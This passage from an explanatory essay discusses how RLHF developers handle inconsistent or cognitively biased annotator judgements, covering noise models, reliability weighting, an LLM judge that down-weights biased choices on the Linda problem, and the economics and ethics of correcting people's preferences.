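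### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for much of this is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. The reactor prompts support this reply, since inattention alone would not make one wording seem more dangerous on average. The greetings support it less well, because someone can pass an attention check and still rate another "Hello" carelessly. In the kidney studies, by contrast, people took longer when they changed their answers.

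Another objection is that statisticians already have models for unreliable answers. A developer could let each annotator's β vary with the type of question, so that it was close to zero for greetings and the reward model learned little from them. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models might fit the data, but argue that different problems need different remedies, and a low β would not show which one is needed. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask a better question when preferences depend on the wording, and fix the interface or screen annotators when people misunderstand the task.

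They also argue that ordinary noise models cannot explain why inconsistent people are more lenient. But their measure may have produced that link, and psychometric models can include a term for how severe each person is. The first part of their reply is stronger, because if each annotator answers each question once, no model can determine from that answer alone whether the person had no view or would have answered differently if the wording had changed.

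### Averaging and correcting ratings

If inconsistency is mostly random, the simplest remedy is to collect more ratings. Think of each rating as a stable part plus an independent error. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part. If both parts have the same variance, the reliability of one rating is 0.5. Averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to a third, which raises reliability to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Nine ratings would raise it to 0.9. In general, if one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has reliability

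n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

When the ratings come from different people, the stable part is only what they have in common, so the formula counts differences in taste as error. When they come from the same person, the errors are independent only if that person doesn't remember their earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. This would measure reliability without improving it much. They estimate that the repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project, but do not report trying them.

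Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, such as a tendency to reward confidence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators under stress may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user, but they have no data on whether this happens. If 20% of comparisons came from stressed annotators, who picked the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, the overall preference for it would rise by 3 points. If it would otherwise have won half its comparisons, its reward would become about 0.12 higher than the other answer's.

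Shared working conditions can make a large dataset less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in five groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. Their judgements provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent people.

Some people also give higher scores than others for the same quality, or use more of the scale. *PEBS* uses partial pooling, also called shrinkage, to correct for this after training a shared reward model. It fits a line for each annotator that converts the model's reward into that person's score. The weight on this line, as opposed to the average line for all annotators, is

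variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of this person's estimate).

Suppose people's average scores differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings vary around each person's average with a standard deviation of 20. After four ratings, both variances in the formula are 100, so someone whose observed average is 16 points above the group's is estimated to be 8 points above. If the observed gap were still 16 points after 16 ratings, the estimate would be 12.8 points.

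On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting people's scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Fitting separate lines without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.7%. But the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicted the preferred answer stayed at 68.3%, because changing the scale of a person's scores doesn't change their order. Most of the improvement came from learning that some people give higher scores in general, which requires no information about the answers. Gender was the only personal characteristic with a statistically reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in one part of the correction.

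Shrinkage can also attribute preferences to people who don't have them. If an annotator scores at random, their true line is flat, but with only a few ratings the method would tilt the estimated line towards everyone else's.

### Estimating who is reliable

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed another approach in 1979, which estimates how each annotator makes mistakes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that shows how likely they are to give each answer for each possible correct answer. The algorithm estimates the correct answers, uses them to estimate the tables, then uses the tables to improve its estimates of the answers. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

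Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first prefers B and the others prefer A, the odds in favour of A are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25.

B is therefore correct with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to MultiPref and to HelpSteer2, another dataset with several judgements per pair. The researchers also gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of a Llama-3-8B model trained by DPO from 35.6 to 38.3, and its Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 46.6. Most other combinations of model and training method also improved, although Qwen2.5-7B trained by DPO fell from 78.2 to 77.1 on Arena-Hard. HelpSteer2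 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator, though a position may not correspond to one person.

The method assumes that every pair has one correct answer. Huang and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical way to combine conflicting judgements, not a claim that only one view is right. But if two annotators consistently prefer kind answers and the other eight prefer informative ones, the algorithm will probably rate the two as unreliable. It also classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally, and left those pairs out of training. The researchers see this as removing ambiguous data, but annotators may have disagreed on some of those pairs because they wanted different things.

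Psychometricians use a separate test, called differential item functioning analysis, to find questions that mean different things to different groups. It compares people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and looks for questions that they still answer differently. Suppose younger and older annotators agree on how harmful most prompts are, but the younger ones rate a prompt containing a slang term as much less harmful. The two groups may have understood the prompt differently. The test can't show whether the cause is the wording or a real difference in values, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reached their judgements. The researchers have not yet applied these tests to either dataset.

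### RLHF as a survey

Survey researchers have long had to decide whom to ask, how to word the questions and what to do with unclear answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that survey methods could improve the data used to train AI. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, go further and describe RLHF as a combination of survey research and content moderation. RLHF resembles a survey because it collects and combines people's judgements, and it resembles content moderation because the result determines what a model may produce.

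D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of established standards for surveys. Pollsters have to define the population their respondents represent, but it is often unclear whom AI annotators are supposed to represent. Companies also tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single label. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosures about RLHF are not enough to judge whether deployed systems reflect a range of views.

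Their criticism complicates Ghafouri and colleagues' recommendation to replace broad terms like "helpful" with specific criteria and examples. If the instructions define a helpful answer as an informative one, someone who would rather receive a kind answer will follow the rule and mark the informative one as better, like the people trained to judge a van's route by total reward. That may be what a developer needs when asking whether a reactor plan is dangerous, but a developer who wants to learn what people want from a chatbot has already partly answered the question in the instructions.

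## Correcting feedback for cognitive bias

Some of the answers annotators give are wrong, and most people make the same mistakes. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

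Most people choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so this answer can't be more probable. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and 80% of bank tellers like her are active feminists, the chance that she is both is 4%.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to find choices that reflect a cognitive bias (a systematic error in judgement) and reduce their influence on the reward model. To do this, they let the rationality parameter β vary with the context, so the same annotator can have a high β for one comparison and a low β for another.

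### Lowering β for biased choices

A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice. The training algorithm then sets

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how steeply β falls around it. β is close to 1 when D is well below θ and close to 0 when D is well above it. Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40 in their main experiment.

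Suppose the judge gives a D of 0.5 to an annotator who picks the feminist bank teller, and a D of 0.3 to one who picks the bank teller. Then

β = σ(30 × (0.4 − 0.5)) = σ(−3) = 0.047 for the biased choice,

β = σ(30 × (0.4 − 0.3)) = σ(3) = 0.953 for the unbiased choice.

The reward model trains on the usual penalty, with β multiplying the difference in scores. When the two answers have equal scores, a biased choice has about a twentieth of the influence of an unbiased one. If three annotators pick the feminist bank teller and one picks the bank teller, a reward model with β = 1 for every choice scores the feminist bank teller 1.10 higher. With the two values of β above, it scores the bank teller, which is the correct answer, about 2.6 higher.

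Lowering β equally for everyone would only stretch the scores and leave the wrong answer with the highest score. The result can be reversed only if β differs between people who gave different answers to the same question.

In the logit model, an annotator's β is set before they choose and determines how probable each choice is, but here the algorithm computes β after seeing the choice. If the correct answer's reward is 1 higher, the formula gives a 72% probability of choosing it and a 49% probability of choosing the other answer, which add up to 121% instead of 100%. So the new β is better understood as a weight that depends on the judge's opinion of their answer than as a description of how people choose.

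One of Horter and colleagues' own tests supports this reading. They tried making β depend only on how likely a question was to trigger a bias, whichever answer the annotator picked. On a small set of questions, the resulting model answered 9.4% correctly, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β and 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer. Adjusting β by question alone did not help because it lowered the weight of right and wrong answers alike. The researchers point out that right answers to tricky questions are especially valuable, for example when someone trained in statistics solves the Linda problem.

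### How well it worked

The main experiment used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one biased. They simulated biased feedback, without human annotators, by marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train the language model Mistral-7B, and tested the result on 2,900 new questions. They also varied the proportion of biased labels.

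| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy, β fixed at 1 | Accuracy, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. With three biased labels to one correct one, ordinary training taught it to give the biased answer nearly every time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made almost no difference, as the logit model would predict, and neither did choosing β at random. With the judge, its accuracy rose well above the original 42.4%. Another model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

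The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it did so less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most 1 point higher. Horter and colleagues find it encouraging that even a poor judge did not make results worse, but accuracy of about 2% leaves little room to fall. For those four biases, training on the biased labels may well have left the model less accurate than it was before training.

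The judge also needed some correct answers in advance. For certain biases it tended to score the correct answer as biased, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse its scores. They also used labelled examples to choose k and θ. When there are only two answers, asking which is more biased is nearly the same as asking which is right. A developer with a judge this good could skip the annotators and train on the judge's choices alone. The researchers do not report how their method compares with doing that, so we can't tell how much the simulated human feedback contributed.

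Real feedback would be harder to correct. An annotator might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not an active feminist. With the figures above, the chance of that is only 1%, so this person would be right to choose the feminist bank teller. The judge would then discount a sound answer to a slightly different question. Many judgements that developers collect also have no right answer, such as whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle about someone's first poem. The judge would still produce a D for each choice, but no labelled examples would show whether it was detecting bias or just favouring one style.

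### Discarding choices made under poor conditions

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which biases can hide. Economists have argued for years about whether this assumption makes sense in behavioural welfare economics, the study of how to judge what is good for people when their choices are inconsistent.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is better for a person without assuming a hidden true utility. They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the wording, the time of day or which option is the default. Roughly, option A counts as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If the person's choice between them changes with the conditions, the analyst has to accept that it is unclear which is better.

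This rule leaves many questions open, so they allow the analyst to discard choices made when the person misunderstood the options. The person may have been distracted, forgotten something important or misjudged the consequences. They define a mistake as a choice made under such conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. When they notice the traffic, they wait. An analyst can therefore ignore the choice to step out without deciding on the visitors' behalf that life is worth more than saving a few seconds.

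The analyst needs evidence that the conditions were poor before excluding a choice. In another of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone chooses one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is written. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to trust the choice based on the spoken description. A test of what the person knew can also provide evidence. When people disagree about whether conditions were good enough, Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether the conclusions change if the analyst includes the disputed choices. A developer could do the same by training one reward model with the comparisons made at the end of long shifts and another without them.

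Unlike the judge's method, this method uses evidence about how the person chose rather than which answer they picked. It would discard a tired annotator's correct answers along with the wrong ones. It also requires some choices made under good conditions. If nearly everyone gets the Linda problem wrong even when rested and attentive, discarding the tired annotators' answers would not change the result. In that case, a developer would need further evidence of misunderstanding, which could come from asking annotators whether a feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

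Many inconsistencies would also remain. On Monday, Tom plans to do his tax form on Saturday, but on Saturday he puts it off until Sunday. He fully understands his options both times. Some would trust his choice on Monday, when the work is too far away to tempt him into delay, while others would trust his choice on Saturday, when he knows what the work feels like. Asking Tom in advance which choice to respect would not settle the matter, because he would be deciding at a distance from the work, as he was on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel would accept both choices and say that they do not show which day is better for him.

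### The rational agent inside

Other economists go further and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that correcting the faults would reveal the chooser's preferences. But nobody has explained how this inner chooser thinks, or why its preferences would be consistent.

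In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and named the price at which they would sell it, while others said how much money they would accept instead of receiving a mug. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the typical valuation was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second. The difference looks irrational, since already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much. However, the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so a judge that saw only one student's answer could not tell whether it was biased.

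Perfect reasoning might not settle the question either. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between a cream cake and a piece of fruit by taking whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever he feels drawn to without making an error in reasoning. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, so his choice would also depend on the display.

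We could require a rational person to always rank the cake and the fruit in the same order. SuperReasoner might then have to pick an order arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to call the result Joe's real preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) argues that economists can correct preferences without imagining an inner agent, by relying on what Beck calls structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as consistency among a person's attitudes. This may answer the objection about psychology. But consistency only requires a student to value the mug equally in both situations, and any price would meet that requirement.

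Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's proposal as similar to the approach they criticise, but their objection seems to weaken it less. If Joe never saw the fruit, Bernheim and Rangel can discard his choice because he misunderstood his options. If he saw both, they accept his choices and do not rank the cake and the fruit. They don't need to know what SuperReasoner would do, but as a result their method often gives no ranking, whereas a reward model has to score every answer.

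The critics also accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity or gas at different prices, and customers often miss the cheapest deal because the tariffs are complicated. Since the products are identical, customers would presumably rather pay less. The Linda problem is similar because the rules of probability provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Horter and colleagues' results therefore come from the kind of case where correction is easiest to defend.

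### Standards for a good assistant

A developer may not need to discover annotators' true preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. An annotator can judge that one recipe is a better answer for a vegan without being vegan or wanting to cook it. The researchers see such judgements as data about a standard that the developer should train the model to meet. For a chatbot, that would be the standard of a good assistant.

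On this view, a developer can justify a correction by saying that a good assistant gets probabilities right, without claiming that people who picked the feminist bank teller secretly preferred the other answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a good assistant recognises that some options are hard to compare, and helps people make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. By that standard, a chatbot should tell Joe about the cake and the fruit but let him decide, and its developer doesn't need to know which he really prefers.

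They are doubtful about correcting preferences directly. A list of known biases may leave out important ones, and learning the biases from behaviour is limited by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that people's goals can't be separated from their mistakes using behaviour alone. Aiming for what people would want if they were better informed works when they only lack facts, but it gives a developer no guidance when someone's values change for other reasons, such as taking up a new way of life.

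Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on the standard for it, but they do not claim to know what people would agree on. Until they agree, the company that writes the annotators' instructions largely decides what counts as a good assistant, and also decides what the judge should treat as a bias.

### What annotators are there to do

Whether a developer may correct annotators also depends on why the annotators' judgements count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence, or exercise authority.

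When annotators extend the designers' judgements, their job is to answer as the designers would if they had time to read every output. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT in this category, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Designers who disagree with such an annotator can use a language model to correct the answer, even if they differ only in taste, as long as the corrections match what the designers want. But they remain fully responsible for the result and cannot present it as the public's view.

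Annotators can instead provide evidence about facts, such as whether a chatbot has recommended a safe dose of a medicine. The designers can't dismiss an answer just because they disagree with it, since the annotators may know better. Correcting the answers is legitimate if it makes the conclusion more accurate, and the designers can test this on questions with known answers. The Linda problem, which asks people which of two statements about a woman is more probable, is also a question of fact.

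When feedback is used as evidence of what a community thinks, only errors in recording people's reactions need correcting, such as clicks on the wrong button or, in some cases, non-attitudes. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people find a joke offensive, and they object more strongly when it names a particular group. Those reactions are what the developer is trying to measure, so discounting them as a framing effect would make the measurement less accurate.

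When annotators have authority, their decisions count because of who they are, much as voters' decisions do. Coyne thinks a group of annotators could have this authority if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company had agreed to be bound by its decisions. He suggests this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. If the company's judge discounted some answers as biased, it would be like an election official discarding ballots from voters who seemed to have reasoned badly. The company could still give annotators better information or ask them to discuss the question before they decide.

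Coyne argues that designers often mix these roles in ways that make no sense. Annotators can't have independent authority if the company removes them for disagreeing with it. He also warns that companies may use annotators to shift responsibility, by claiming to follow other people's judgement while keeping control. Bias correction could make this harder to notice. In Horter and colleagues' main experiment, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, and the method worked by giving most of them very little weight. A company that did this with real annotators could still say it had trained its model on human feedback.

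Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for different qualities, because one answer can raise several kinds of question. An annotator who rejects a chatbot's medical advice may think the dose is wrong, the tone is cold, or both. If the annotator gives only an overall verdict, a judge that discounts it because the annotator was mistaken about the dose also discounts their opinion of the tone. With separate ratings, the developer could correct the dose rating and leave the tone rating unchanged.

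### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good, when a language model decides that people's explicit feedback does not reflect what they really want. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is insufficient because research can show that people are inconsistent without showing which of their choices to override, as in the mug experiment.

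A better reply is that annotators lose nothing when a developer discounts their answer to the Linda problem, but users get wrong answers if the developer doesn't. Horter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and overlooks signs of heart failure. A developer who discounts that doctor's judgement does so to protect patients, so the correction is not paternalistic towards the doctor. Nor does it override the patients, who presumably want to know what is wrong with them. Similarly, someone who pulls an American visitor back from the kerb is helping them cross the road safely, which is what they already want to do.

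This defence works only when users share the aim that the correction serves. If a judge decided that everyone who chose the cake was biased, and the chatbot learned to recommend fruit, the developer would be putting health above pleasure on behalf of users who might disagree. Those users could ignore the advice, but many may follow it without much thought.

Developers could reduce the risk by returning disputed comparisons to the annotators with the judge's explanation. Many people would probably change their answer once they saw why someone can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and they would then have made the correction themselves. The explanation would have to be neutral, since annotators might otherwise defer to the judge. If an annotator learns that the cake was at the front of the counter and still wants it, the developer has no reason to change the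 label.
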